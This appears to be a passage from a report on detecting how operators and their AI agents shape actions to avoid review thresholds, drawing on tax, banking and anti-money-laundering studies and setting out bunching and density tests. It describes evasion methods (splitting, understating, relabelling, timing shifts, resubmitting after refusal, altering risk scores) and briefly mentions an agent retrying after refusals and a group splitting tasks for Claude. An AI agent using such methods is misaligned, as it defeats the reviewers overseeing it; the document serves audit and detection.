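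Suppose the contractor knows only that the line is somewhere between $450 and $550, with every amount equally likely. Each dollar it takes off a refund in that range reduces the chance of review by one percentage point. This saves 15 cents on average and costs 20 cents, so lowering the refund does not pay. If the contractor can narrow the range to between $480 and $520, each dollar reduces the chance by 2.5 points and saves 37.5 cents. It now pays to go all the way down to $480, where the refund is certain to pass. In general, if the range is w dollars wide, lowering pays only if

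c/w > k, or w < c/k.

The range of uncertainty therefore has to be wider than the $75 gap that would appear if the contractor knew the line exactly. If it is narrower, the surplus moves to the lower edge of the range, and the contractor lowers even $490 refunds that would have passed anyway.

Operators who guess differently about where the review line is will aim for different refund amounts. Some will aim too high, and their refunds will fall in the range above the line that would otherwise be empty. *Causal Inference Under Threshold Manipulation* (Kubota and Sugasawa, 2025) describes a similar pattern in marketing, where customers spend more to reach a reward. Customers may not know the exact threshold or may have limited control over their spending, so the excess of customers spreads out around the threshold, and there may be no empty range beside it.

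Uncertainty about the review threshold offers less protection when splitting a payment is cheap. An agent could spend 10 cents to split a $900 refund into three $300 payments, each of which would stay below the threshold wherever it fell between $450 and $550.

### Spanish firms and the tax auditors

The model assumes that wanting to avoid scrutiny is enough to change a reading. Tax data seldom allow a clean test of this, because crossing a tax threshold usually also changes the tax due. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) found an exception in Spain, where a Large Taxpayers Unit has monitored firms with annual revenue above €6 million since 1995.

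Firms on both sides of the line pay the same taxes and have the same reporting duties. The same computer system checks their returns against information from banks and trading partners. The follow-up differs because the unit has more auditors per firm, and on average they are better qualified and more experienced.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez write the probability that the authority detects evasion as

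δ = φh(u),

where u is the revenue a firm hides, h(u) rises with that amount, and φ is the effort that auditors put into following up. At €6 million φ jumps, while the function h stays the same. The firm's benefit from staying below the line, like the contractor's c, is the extra scrutiny it avoids. Its cost of doing so, like k, includes keeping a second set of books and turning away customers who want to pay by card.

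The data are the accounts of 285,570 firms that reported revenue of between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. More firms reported revenue just below the line, and fewer just above it, than in a counterfactual distribution. Firms that would otherwise have been in the affected range above the line cut their reported revenue by an average of €94,000, or 1.6 per cent. This average includes firms that did not react. Those that did react cut their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6 to 8.7 per cent. The upper figure is the width of the range with missing firms, so it corresponds to the $75 gap in the refund log.

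Since taxes are the same on both sides of the line, the difference in monitoring is the most likely cause. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez also checked a separate threshold, below which small firms paid a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, and found no clustering there. Firms passed up a legal tax saving but adjusted their revenue to avoid the auditors, which suggests that many expected closer monitoring to be expensive.

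A firm can stay below €6 million by selling less or by reporting less than it sells. If firms had only sold less, both materials and wages should have risen as a share of revenue at the line. The wage share did rise, but the materials share fell sharply. This pattern is hard to explain without some false reporting, though it does not prove what any one firm did. It also suggests why the auditors mattered so much, since a firm with accurate books has little to fear from them.

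The response was strongest where auditors had more records to check. In industries that sell less than 10 per cent of their output to final consumers, such as metal manufacturing and transport, the average cut was between €110,000 and €150,000. Among retailers, restaurants and hotels, which sell mostly to consumers, it was €60,000 to €70,000. A business customer records its purchases to claim tax credits, so auditors can compare its records with the seller's, whereas a diner who pays cash usually leaves no such record. The difference remained after controlling for the number of employees and the share of fixed assets.

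For the retailer, better reviews can therefore increase shaping. If staff start checking every held refund against the original order, they will refuse more doubtful claims. The contractor's c then rises for those claims, so the contractor has reason to lower or split more of them. The retailer still benefits from the checks staff make, but should expect the gap above $500 to widen.

The Spanish surplus did not fit the simple model exactly. It began at about €5.7 million, and many firms still reported revenue just above the line. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez suggest that a firm may be unable to hide only part of a large sale, so it must omit the whole sale and ends up well below the line. Some firms may also have split into several companies, a practice the Spanish tax agency has documented.

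The study supports the assumption that people adjust a number to avoid scrutiny even when nothing else depends on it. Its amounts don't apply to agents, because a Spanish firm reports its revenue once a year and may face back taxes and fines, while a contractor may issue hundreds of refunds a day and risk $15 on each.

### Why many people do not respond

One objection to the model is that people often fail to do what would benefit them. In Spain, the gap between the two estimates implies that about two-thirds of the firms that belonged just above the line stayed there. Some may have been honest, and others may have found it too difficult to change their accounts.

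This can be measured more clearly at Pakistan's tax notches, because just above each one is a range of incomes that nobody should choose. A later version of the study, which Waseem included in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, reports that a self-employed person who earned one rupee over 500,000 owed an extra 12,500 rupees in tax. Someone who earned 505,000 rupees therefore kept less than someone who earned 500,000. Economists call such a range strictly dominated, because a person could work less and have more money.

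Even so, about 90 per cent of the wage earners who belonged in these ranges stayed there, as did 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to optimisation frictions, such as the cost of changing one's income, inattention and misunderstanding of the rules. If a is the share of people who do not respond, the observed surplus is 1 − a times what it would be without frictions. Without frictions, the surplus would therefore have been ten times as large for wage earners and two to five times as large for the self-employed.

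Kleven and Waseem found fewer of these mistakes among people who had filed tax returns before and among those who showed other signs of understanding the system. People who had made the mistake before were more likely to make it again, though Waseem reports that such mistakes slowly became less common. Those who did respond to the line hit it precisely, which suggests that the main obstacle was deciding to act at all.

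Frictions also depend on how much is at stake. *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* measures frictions by the losses people will tolerate before changing their behaviour. A contractor with 20 held refunds a month loses $300 to reviews and may never think about it, while one with 2,000 loses $30,000 and will probably assign someone to the problem.

This evidence applies only partly to operators. Each Pakistani taxpayer had to notice the notch and act on it individually, but a contractor that notices the $500 line once can give its agent a single instruction that covers every refund. An inattentive contractor may not adjust any. One contractor's log is therefore likely to show either a strong response or none, while the combined records of a payment company with thousands of business customers may look more like the Pakistani data.

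Refunds slightly above the line can help a retailer tell whether its contractor is lowering refunds to avoid review. Lowering a $501 refund costs 20 cents and avoids a $15 review, so a contractor that does this should have almost no refunds just above the line. If they are as common as usual, the contractor either has not noticed the opportunity or has chosen not to take it.

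## The ways inputs are shaped

An operator can lower a refund or split it to change the amount that the gate compares with the threshold. The operator can also change an action's category, date or wording, or the facts behind its risk score. Reviewers can rarely detect these changes from the gate's own log, because it records the values after the operator has shaped them. A reviewer has to compare the logged values with another record.

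| Method | What the operator changes | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The number of actions | Other payments for the same purpose |
| Understating | The value at the time of the check | The final value |
| Relabelling | The category | What the action actually did |
| Moving in time | The date or hour | When the need for the action arose |
| Resubmitting | The wording | The request that was refused |
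| Altering a risk score | A factor, its weight or an exemption | The history of the settings |

### Splitting

Ukrainian law requires banks to check customers more fully when they exchange more than UAH 400,000 in cash. In August 2026 the National Bank of Ukraine, the country's central bank, told banks it had found many cases of people splitting exchanges to avoid these checks. According to Interfax-Ukraine, the same people made several exchanges in one day, each below UAH 400,000 but together above it.

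The central bank also found signs that some customers were linked to each other and to bank employees. People gathered near the cash desks, talked, and passed each other money, phones and bags of cash. Some changed clothing or wore hats and sunglasses, which the central bank took as an attempt to avoid facial recognition. Others brought in third parties, including minors. Employees took part in exchanges for other people without identifying them to the bank, and processed some exchanges when no customer was at the desk.

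Some receipts were false. They gave different personal details for exchanges that, according to the video recordings, the same person had made, or gave ages that did not match the people on camera. A search of the receipts alone would have missed these cases, because the exchanges appeared to belong to different customers. Some banks broke the law by giving the central bank incomplete recordings or none.

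Interfax-Ukraine does not report the number of cases, so the findings are better evidence of how splitting is done than of how common it is. The central bank said it would assess the legal consequences of every case it had found.

In the refund example, the retailer can easily connect two $450 refunds that carry the same order number. Connecting them would be harder if the contractor sent the second refund to another member of the household, or if one of the retailer's own employees helped keep the two separate. The retailer would then need records that the contractor does not write, which would serve the same purpose as the video in Ukraine. Examples are the original order, the delivery address and the card used to pay.

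Splitting can also leave a trace in serial numbers. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a legal summary of action by US regulators, describes more than 680,000 money orders that two online car auction businesses received between October 2020 and May 2025. They fell into roughly 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million, or about three money orders and $3,000 per group. The orders in a group were often sequentially numbered and for round amounts, and together came to just under $3,000, the threshold for identification.

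This pattern fitted a known laundering scheme in which criminals buy vehicles with illicit money and export them, but the bank's monitoring did not distinguish money orders from similar instruments. In 2022 compliance staff recommended closing one of the two customers' accounts, citing more than 100 money-laundering cases. The team that managed the relationship objected, and the bank adopted a mitigation plan instead.

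An agent's log may help link refunds from the same task, since they can share credentials and follow each other within seconds. KPMG advises firms to examine sequences of actions together with the agent's credentials, tools and timing. Its red flags include one agent rapidly opening several accounts, often at different institutions, which resembles the use of linked customers in Ukraine. KPMG offers no measurements to support this advice.

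In 1986, the US Congress made it a crime to structure transactions to evade banks' cash reports, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. No such law protects a private review threshold, so the retailer would have to prohibit splitting in its contract.

Splitting also works on actions that don't involve an amount. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an espionage group it calls GTG-1002 had split its work for Claude into small pieces that each looked harmless.

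### Understating a value that later grows

Some gates check a value only once, before the action begins, so an operator can enter a low figure and raise it after approval. The equivalent in public procurement is a contract that the buyer enlarges after the award, as happened with nearly half of the Colombian purchases bunched below the tender threshold.

Suppose the contractor's agent enters the $900 claim as a $450 refund. The gate passes it, and two minutes later the agent amends the refund to $900. If the retailer's software treats the amendment as a correction to an approved refund, the gate never checks the new amount. This differs from splitting, where each payment goes through the gate and passes.

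How this appears in the log depends on what the software stores. If it overwrites the old value, the retailer sees a $900 refund with no review, which looks like a fault in the gate. If it stores only the value at the time of the check, the retailer sees an ordinary $450 refund. The retailer needs both values, and the time of each change, to see what happened.

Some honest estimates also turn out too low, so the retailer can compare refunds that start just below the $500 review threshold with refunds that start well below it. Suppose 16 of 40 refunds entered at $450 to $500 later grow past $500, while only two of 40 entered at $300 to $350 grow by a similar proportion. Ordinary estimating errors should affect both groups, so the retailer would have reason to look more closely at the 16.

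The timing of an increase is more informative for agents than for public buyers. A building contract may grow over several months because the builders discover problems, and an auditor may struggle to tell which increases the buyer foresaw. An innocent explanation is much less likely when a refund doubles within two minutes and the customer has sent no new message. The agent may still have made an error, so the retailer should check whether the contractor's instructions called for the amendment.

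The same problem arises when the amount spent becomes known only as the work proceeds. An agent might start an advertising campaign estimated at $400 and keep renewing it until it has spent $900. If the gate compares only the estimate with the threshold, the operator has a reason to keep estimates low.

Some understated values never increase later, as with the Spanish firms that hid revenue to avoid the auditors. The operator's own records then contain no later figure to compare with the first, so the reviewer must rely on records from customers, suppliers or banks.

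### Relabelling an action

When a review gate depends on an action's category, the operator can move the action into a category that nobody reviews. This is easiest when the operator decides which category applies.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, lets employers decide for themselves whether it covers their hiring tools. An employer that uses an automated tool to make hiring decisions must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. But the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so an employer that describes its tool as one input among many can conclude that it needs no audit.

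*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers during the law's first year and found published audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The rest may have used no such tool, decided that theirs was outside the law, or ignored the law. An outsider cannot tell which, because an employer does not have to publish why it decided it was not covered.

Later enforcement findings suggest that some of the silence did reflect non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. But these findings do not show that any employer changed its tool's description to avoid an audit.

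A US banking case from 2018 provides better evidence of deliberate relabelling. *BSA AML Failures Prove Costly*, by the law firm Manatt, describes a bank that kept a "Verified List" of accounts and failed to monitor or investigate their transactions adequately. Staff had instructions to "aggressively increase" the number of accounts on the list, which grew from fewer than 10 customers in 2009 to more than 1,000 in 2012. According to the plea agreement, executives knew about the failures and tried to hide them from regulators during a 2012 examination. The bank had to pay almost $369 million in forfeiture and fines.

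The bank relabeled the customers on that list, so they did not have to change their transactions. The evidence was the list's growth, which an examiner could have found by comparing its length from one year to the next.

A retailer can make a similar comparison between categories. Suppose it reviews refunds above $500 but not "order corrections", a category meant for pricing mistakes. Before the rule, the contractor recorded 40 refunds and five corrections above $500 each month. Afterward, it records six refunds and 39 corrections. The total is still 45, but most of these large payments have moved to the unreviewed category.

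Such a shift may have an innocent cause, such as the retailer changing its definitions in the same month or the contractor starting to apply them properly. Reading a sample of the 39 corrections should show whether they followed pricing mistakes, as genuine corrections do, or customer complaints, which would indicate relabelled refunds.

Relabelling is harder with agents than with hiring tools when software categorises each action by the tool the agent uses. If the agent calls the refund tool, the log records a refund, even if the contractor calls it something else. This protection is weaker where a different tool has the same effect, such as one that issues store credit, or where the agent declares its own actions, as under Singapore's SAFR proposal.

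### Moving an action in time

A threshold may apply only during a certain period, or to the total for a day. The operator can then change only the timing of the action, as public buyers do when they move purchases to before a ban takes effect.

The Ukrainian central bank also found that some customers had split similar currency exchanges across several days, which it regarded as a way to avoid identification and verification. Checking each day's exchanges separately would not have connected them.

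The Foster Bank, a US bank, had the same weakness in its records, according to a 2006 penalty quoted in slides by the accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen (2018). The bank used a log of large cash transactions to look for structuring, but managers could not use it to add up a customer's activity over several days. US banks must total a customer's cash deposits within a single business day, so customers who want to avoid a report have a reason to spread their deposits over several days.

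In the refund example, suppose the retailer announces that it will raise the threshold from $500 to $700 on 1 December to cope with the holiday rush. A customer claims $650 on 29 November. The contractor can send the claim to review at once, or have the agent wait two days and issue the refund without review.

Waiting also costs the contractor money, because it receives its fee later and the customer may complain. If each day of waiting costs it $5 and a review costs it $15, it gains by waiting less than three days. It would therefore hold claims that arrive on 29 and 30 November until 1 December, and send those from 27 November or earlier to review. The log should show unusually few refunds between $500 and $700 at the end of November and unusually many on 1 December.

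The time between each claim and its refund is more informative than the refund date alone. If the holiday rush had slowed the contractor down, refunds of $300 and $900 would be late too. If only refunds between $500 and $700 are late, the threshold change is the more likely reason. The retailer needs its own record of when each claim arrived, because an operator that controls the claim date can remove the delay from the log.

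Operators can also submit requests when staff are too busy to answer, so that the system approves them automatically. This differs from the other methods because the measured value may stay above the review threshold. The retailer would notice a cluster of automatic approvals at busy times.

### Resubmitting after a refusal

An operator can learn from a refusal, especially one the system explains to the agent, and then submit the same action in different words. The practitioner's agent did something similar when it tried another approach after several refusals, although no operator had told it to.

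The Bank of America case involved a different kind of repeated submission, in which the bank reran a test of its own monitoring system. Legal 500 reports that the first test had revealed gaps, and that in 2023 the bank's then head of financial crimes directed a senior manager to repeat it. The second test's conclusion was that the system was "working as intended". When the bank later lowered its threshold and re-examined past activity, it found that it should have filed nearly 8,900 more suspicious activity reports, covering almost $4 billion. The first result was closer to the truth, and an auditor who received only the second would have been misled.

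Suppose the agent requests a $900 refund because a parcel never arrived. The retailer's staff refuse because the courier has a signature for it. An hour later the agent requests the same amount for the same customer and order, changing only the reason, and now says the goods arrived damaged.

As the Cursor example showed, trying again raises the chance of passing. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one passes is 27 per cent after three attempts and 65 per cent after ten. These figures may overstate the effect of repetition alone, because real attempts share many of the same facts and so are not independent. But an operator that learns from each explanation may improve its chances with each attempt.

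A limit on repeated attempts helps if someone other than the operator learns when it is reached. Claude Code's auto mode asks the user what to do after repeated blocks. If the user is the contractor, that means asking the party that wanted the action, and the retailer never learns of the refusals.

To find resubmissions, the retailer has to keep refused requests as well as approved ones and match them by order and customer. It can then check what changed between attempts. An honest second request usually adds new evidence, such as a photograph the customer forgot to attach. A second request that contradicts the first and adds no evidence is more suspicious, although the customer may have changed their story and the agent may only have passed it on.

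### Altering the inputs to a risk score

A risk score combines several facts into one reading. In its simplest form, the score is

S = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f is a fact about the action and each w is the number of points that the fact carries. The gate holds the action if S reaches the threshold. An operator can lower the score by changing a fact, reducing a weight, or obtaining an exemption that removes a factor from the sum.

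Suppose the retailer scores each refund by adding four points if there is no photograph, four if the customer made another claim that month, and three if the amount is above $300. It holds refunds that score ten or more. A $450 refund with all three features scores 11. If the contractor can remove the repeat-claim points by marking the customer as "trusted", the score drops to seven and the refund passes. The amount has not changed, so a search for clusters of refunds just under $500 would miss it.

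Bank of America's monitoring had faults in its weights and exemptions, and US regulators penalised the bank in October 2026. The penalties totalled more than $1.21 billion, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Announces Record Enforcement Actions Against Bank of America*. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) assessed $1.2 billion of this and gave the bank credit for the $750 million penalty from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank admits the facts and violations that the order sets out.

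The bank's system, Event Processor, assigned points to alerts and grouped them by customer. It opened a case for an investigator only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. Legal 500 reports that the bank originally set this threshold by judgement and kept it until December 2023. Internal tests repeatedly showed that some high-risk factors carried only one point, so a customer could set off 19 such alerts within that period without triggering a case. If each alert had carried five points, the fourth would have triggered one.

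When the bank tested the groups just below 20 points, 38 to 45 per cent led to suspicious activity reports. The share should have been far lower if the score had separated risky customers from safe ones. This does not mean that customers had shaped their activity to score 19, because poorly chosen weights can produce the same result.

*What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) reports that the bank went further for certain exempt customers, setting the factors for structuring and cash machine activity to zero. However many structuring alerts such a customer set off, they added nothing to the score. The bank may have had a practical motive, since a shop that deposits its takings every day could trigger many false alarms. Crowley and Priamursky argue that exempt status alone should not suppress monitoring, and that developers should keep exemption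 and monitoring separate.

The bank's software also released a payment automatically when its alert matched criteria that an analyst had previously cleared as a false positive. One analyst's decision could become a standing rule with no written explanation. If the retailer's gate worked this way, once staff approved one $900 refund for water damage, the software would pass every similar claim. The contractor would only have to make new requests resemble the approved one.

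A retailer can look for this by checking how many automatic releases were based on each human decision and how old that decision is. If one approval from March has led to 200 automatic refunds by October, staff should examine some of them, even if the original approval was correct.

Inputs can also be wrong when nobody has shaped them. Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026) is a specialist blog post on the bank's separate $11.7 million sanctions settlement. It describes software that chose intermediary banks from an outside vendor's directory. In March 2022 the bank learned that the directory included banks under US sanctions. This was one of four problems behind 475 apparent violations.

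The findings do not establish that Bank of America set its scores to avoid review. The bank admitted that it wilfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act from 2018 to 2025, but reckless disregard counts as wilful in civil cases under that law, so the admission does not show why the bank chose a particular weight or exemption.

Evidence suggests that the cost of review played a part. Legal 500 reports that a 2021 recalibration lowered the risk weights overall, and that the bank framed it around "case load reduction" and a "permissible" loss of suspicious activity reports. When the bank eventually lowered its threshold, it expected to conduct twice as many investigations and need about 750 more staff. FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs.

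Review capacity fell short even for the activity the system detected. According to Crowley and Priamursky, the OCC found that 18 to 44 per cent of the suspicious activity captured between 2019 and 2023 was never investigated, and that 200,000 alerts had no investigator in 2024. Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026) attributes the missing reports to both a shortage of investigators and software that did not open cases.

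An organisation can properly limit the number of cases if it weighs the burden of review against the harm from missed errors, as in *Queue & AI*. For most of the period, Bank of America had no sound way to make that comparison because it had no objective limit on how many suspicious cases it was prepared to miss.

The bank's system followed fixed rules, and it is unclear whether it used AI. The bank also controlled both the score and the budget for investigators, whereas the retailer and its contractor are separate companies with different interests. The retailer's position would be close to the bank's if it let the contractor maintain the list of trusted customers, because the contractor benefits from fewer reviews and would then control part of the score.

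The retailer should therefore record who changes a weight or exemption, when, and for which customers. Staff should also examine some refunds that score just below the review threshold. If they would have refused 20 out of 50, refunds that should be held are scoring too low, and the record may show whether the contractor's changes are responsible.

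## Testing a log for clustering below a threshold

A statistical test can cover the whole log, whereas the retailer has to choose individual refunds to compare with the original order or an earlier refusal. The test compares the number of refunds just below and just above the review threshold with the numbers expected from a smooth distribution. A large difference is evidence of bunching, but it doesn't identify which refunds the contractor adjusted to avoid review.

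### What the log must hold

For each action, the test needs the operator, the time, the outcome, the threshold in force at that moment, and the exact value that the review system compared with that threshold. Rounding values in the log, for example from $487.20 to $500, creates artificial clusters.

The test has to account for changes in the threshold. When the retailer raises its threshold from $500 to $700 for the holidays, a $680 refund is above the threshold in November and below it in December. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011) had the same problem in *Adjustment Costs and Labor Supply Elasticities*, because Denmark's top income tax bracket began at a different income each year. They subtracted the year's cutoff from each person's income, so that zero always marked the cutoff. In the retailer's log, a $480 refund in November and a $680 refund in December would both become −$20.

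Recording the operator lets the retailer test each contractor separately. If ten contractors issue 1,000 refunds each and only one deliberately keeps them below the threshold, the other nine make the cluster harder to detect in the combined log. But separate tests produce more false alarms. With 100 honest contractors and a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, the retailer should expect to flag five, so it needs a stricter standard for flagging each one.

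The log must also keep the refunds that staff refuse. Suppose staff refuse one in five held refunds and the log lists only those paid. A bin above the line that should contain 110 refunds then contains 88, and 22 appear to be missing even though the contractor moved none below the line. For this reason, Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, treat selective gaps in the data as a form of manipulation. They re-examined a study of Romanian high schools that lacked exam grades for students who never sat the exam. The original conclusions for towns with only two schools did not hold up once they allowed for the missing students.

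### From a log to an estimate

The standard method has five steps:

1. Sort the readings into bins, with one boundary exactly at the line.
2. Set aside the bins near the line, where shaping may have changed the counts.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the other bins and extend it across the range set aside. This curve is the counterfactual distribution.
4. Add up the excess mass below the line and the missing mass above it.
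5. Resample the log many times and repeat the calculation, to see how much the result varies by chance.

Refunds of exactly $500 belong in the bin below the line because they pass the gate without review. Many of the shaped refunds may be for exactly that amount. If the retailer counted them in the upper bin, it would find a surplus above the line where it should find a gap.

The curve is usually a polynomial. If m is the midpoint of a bin, the number of refunds the curve predicts there is

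n̂ = β₀ + β₁m + β₂m² + … + βₚmᵖ,

where the fit determines each β, and p sets how many times the curve can bend. Chetty and colleagues used p = 7, with bins 1,000 kroner wide, and set aside 7,500 kroner on each side of the cutoff. They found an excess equal to 81 per cent of the curve's average height in that range.

If the excluded range is too narrow, the fit includes bins that shaping has already changed, which distorts the curve and hides part of the effect. A wider range avoids this but leaves the curve with less data near the threshold, where its prediction matters most.

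Chetty and colleagues also raised the curve above the cutoff until its total matched the number of people in the data. This correction makes sense when people move from above the cutoff to below it, because each person added below is one fewer above. It would be wrong for a log full of split refunds, because splitting one large refund into several small ones increases the total number of records.

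To resample the log, the retailer draws refunds from it at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the sample is as large as the log. Some refunds then appear more than once and others not at all. The retailer recounts the bins, refits the curve and recalculates the excess and missing mass. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the 5th percentile of the results as a lower confidence limit. If that limit is above zero, chance variation in the refunds is an unlikely explanation for the cluster.

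### An example with 10,000 refunds

Suppose the retailer sorts 10,000 refunds into $25 bins. The curve predicts 120 refunds in the last bin below the threshold (up to and including $500) and 110 in the first bin above it. The actual counts are 210 and 40.

The excess mass is 210 − 120 = 90, and the missing mass is 110 − 40 = 70. Together they are (90 + 70) / 10,000 = 1.6 per cent of all refunds. This figure is often called the manipulated share, but it counts a lowered refund twice, once as missing from the upper bin and once as excess in the lower bin. If the contractor had moved 80 refunds from the upper bin to the lower one, the manipulated share would also be 1.6 per cent, even though only 0.8 per cent of refunds had moved.

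If refunds arrive independently, the count in a bin typically varies by about the square root of its expected value. For the lower bin this is √120, or about 11, so the excess of 90 refunds is roughly eight times the usual variation. For the upper bin it is √110, or about 10.5, so the shortfall of 70 is nearly seven times the usual variation. Resampling the log with the curve held fixed would give a lower limit of about 1.3 per cent. Refitting the curve for each resample would probably lower that limit somewhat. A poor fit alone could explain the result only if the true distribution fell from 210 refunds to 40 between neighbouring bins.

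The square-root rule assumes that refunds are independent, which needs checking. If a faulty batch of $490 coffee machines led to 60 refunds in one week, those refunds would have a single cause, and the rule would understate the variation. An agent can create the same problem by applying one instruction to hundreds of cases. The retailer can keep related refunds together by resampling whole days or product lines instead of single refunds.

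The excess is larger than the shortfall by 20. The contractor may also have lowered refunds from above $525, in which case the next bins up should be short too. Or it may have split refunds. Turning a $900 refund into payments of $500 and $400 adds one refund to the bin below the line and removes none from the bin just above. The difference could also be due to chance, since the two bins contain 250 refunds where the curve predicts 230, and a total of that size varies by about 15. The retailer therefore has strong evidence of bunching but almost none about whether the contractor lowered refunds or split them.

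### A Danish bank with secret thresholds

*Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025) used this method to check whether criminals had learned the confidential alert thresholds of Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. The bank uses these thresholds to choose transactions for review. Employees at other banks have helped money launderers, so a bank may reasonably worry that a leaked threshold will lead to splitting, also known as smurfing.

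Jensen and colleagues measured each transaction by the logarithm of its size relative to the threshold, because the amounts roughly followed a bell curve on that scale. They then calculated

ζ = Σ(nᵢ − n̂ᵢ) below the line + Σ(n̂ᵢ − nᵢ) above it,

where nᵢ is the share of transactions in bin i and n̂ᵢ the share that the curve predicts. They resampled the data 10,000 times and took the 5th percentile as the lower limit.

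Their bins were much wider than $25. By their formula, the top of each bin is roughly twice the bottom, so with a $500 threshold, the bin just below it would run from about $250 to $500. That bin would include both halves of a $900 refund split evenly. However, a cluster at exactly $500 would stand out less, because the bin would also include all the other refunds down to about $250.

To test how much splitting the method could detect, Jensen and colleagues simulated 50,000 transactions of one type and 250,000 of another. They removed a small share of the transactions above the threshold and replaced them with smaller ones below it. The table gives their results with one bin set aside below the threshold and two above, the same range where they added the splitting. The actual change is the number of transactions removed and added, as a share of the total.

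| Transactions | Share split | Removed | Added | Actual change | Estimate (lower limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | None | 0 | 0 | 0% | −0.46% (−0.85%) |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 49 | 106 | 0.3% | −0.15% (−0.57%) |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 249 | 534 | 1.6% | 1.05% (0.61%) |
| 250,000 | None | 0 | 0 | 0% | −0.02% (−0.23%) |
| 250,000 | 0.1% | 249 | 554 | 0.3% | 0.30% (0.10%) |
| 250,000 | 0.5% | 1,247 | 2,807 | 1.6% | 1.50% (1.29%) |

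The method detected splitting of 0.5 per cent in both sets, whichever range was set aside. It detected splitting of 0.1 per cent only in the larger set, and only with two of the three ranges. In the smaller set, the curve was off by 0.46 points even without any splitting, which is more than the 0.3-point change the method needed to detect.

The real data, from 2019, included two types of transaction in about the same numbers as the simulations. No lower limit was above zero, so Jensen and colleagues found no evidence of smurfing or of leaked thresholds. They note that this cannot prove that the bank's controls are effective.

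The null result for the less common type of transaction is weaker than the simulations suggest. One estimate was −3.22 per cent, so the bank had far fewer transactions below the line, or far more above it, than the curve predicted. Splitting would have the opposite effect, so the curve probably fitted badly. An error that large could hide the 1.6-point change that was easy to detect in simulated data. The null result for the more common type is more convincing because its estimates were between −0.46 and 0.12 per cent.

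Launderers at the bank also had less reason to stay just below a threshold than the retailer's contractor has. The bank did not flag every transaction above a threshold, and other rules could flag transactions below one. The contractor can read the threshold in its contract, but launderers would have needed a leak to learn the bank's. The absence of bunching in the Danish data is therefore weak evidence of how contractors behave, but the method would work on their logs too.

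### Comparing the log before and after a change

Spar Nord stopped using one of its thresholds in 2020 or 2021, which allowed a second check. If launderers had been staying below that threshold, they would have had less reason to do so afterwards, so the distribution of amounts should have changed. Jensen and colleagues compared the last month before the change with the same period a year later.

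The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two periods without a fitted curve. For every amount, it calculates the share of transactions at or below that amount in each period, then finds the largest difference between the two shares. The p-value was 0.26, so a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time if nothing had changed. Two months of data gave nearly the same result.

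This check could have detected a large response to the threshold, but not one as small as the curve method can detect. If each month contained about 4,200 transactions, a twelfth of the 2019 total, the largest difference would have to reach about three percentage points to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Splitting 0.5 per cent of transactions, as in the simulations, would shift the shares by only about half a point.

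It also responds to any other change between the two periods. When Jensen and colleagues went back more than two months, the distributions did differ significantly, which they attribute to the Covid-19 lockdown changing how people spent money. If a retailer changed its threshold on 1 December, Christmas shopping could similarly affect the comparison.

If the contractor keeps a history of its agent's instructions, the retailer can compare refunds before and after each revision. A gap above $500 that appears the day after a revision is stronger evidence than one that was always there, because few other causes would start on that day.

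### Testing for a jump at the line

A density test compares only the heights of the distribution just below and just above the threshold, so it does not need a curve fitted across it. If nobody adjusts refund amounts to stay under a $500 threshold, refunds of $499 should be about as common as refunds of $501.

*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) introduced the test for economists who compare people on either side of a cutoff. That comparison can mislead if people choose their side. The analyst first counts the readings in very narrow bins, none of which crosses the cutoff, then fits a straight line to the bins on each side separately, giving the most weight to those nearest the cutoff. The bandwidth, h, sets how far from the cutoff the fit extends.

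If g₋ and g₊ are the fitted numbers of refunds per dollar just below and just above the line, the estimated jump is

θ = ln g₊ − ln g₋,

and its standard error, which measures how much θ varies by chance, is approximately

√[(24 / 5h)(1/g₊ + 1/g₋)].

The retailer's log has 210 refunds in the $25 below the threshold, or 8.4 per dollar, and 40 in the $25 above it, or 1.6 per dollar. If those averages also hold right at the threshold and h is $25, θ is ln(1.6/8.4) = −1.66, with a standard error of 0.38. The drop is 4.4 times its standard error, well above the factor of about two that analysts usually require.

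McCrary tried the test on elections to the US House of Representatives, where neither side can easily control the exact count, and found no jump at 50 per cent. He found strong evidence of manipulation in the House's roll-call votes on bills, where members know how their colleagues will vote and can trade favours. The test gave the expected result in both settings. The Danish study offers no such check on the test, because nobody knows whether the bank's thresholds had leaked.

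*Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) describes a test that doesn't use bins. It starts from the share of refunds at or below each amount. As the amount increases, this share rises faster where refunds are more common, so its slope measures how common they are. The test compares the slope just below the threshold with the slope just above it. The analyst has to choose only a bandwidth, while McCrary's test also needs a bin width.

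They demonstrate it on Head Start, a US programme for poor children. In 1965 the federal government helped the 300 poorest counties apply for funding. It rated each county's poverty using the 1960 census, so the counties could hardly have changed their ratings. Neither the new test nor McCrary's found a significant jump. The two recommended versions of the new test gave p-values of 0.25 and 0.61.

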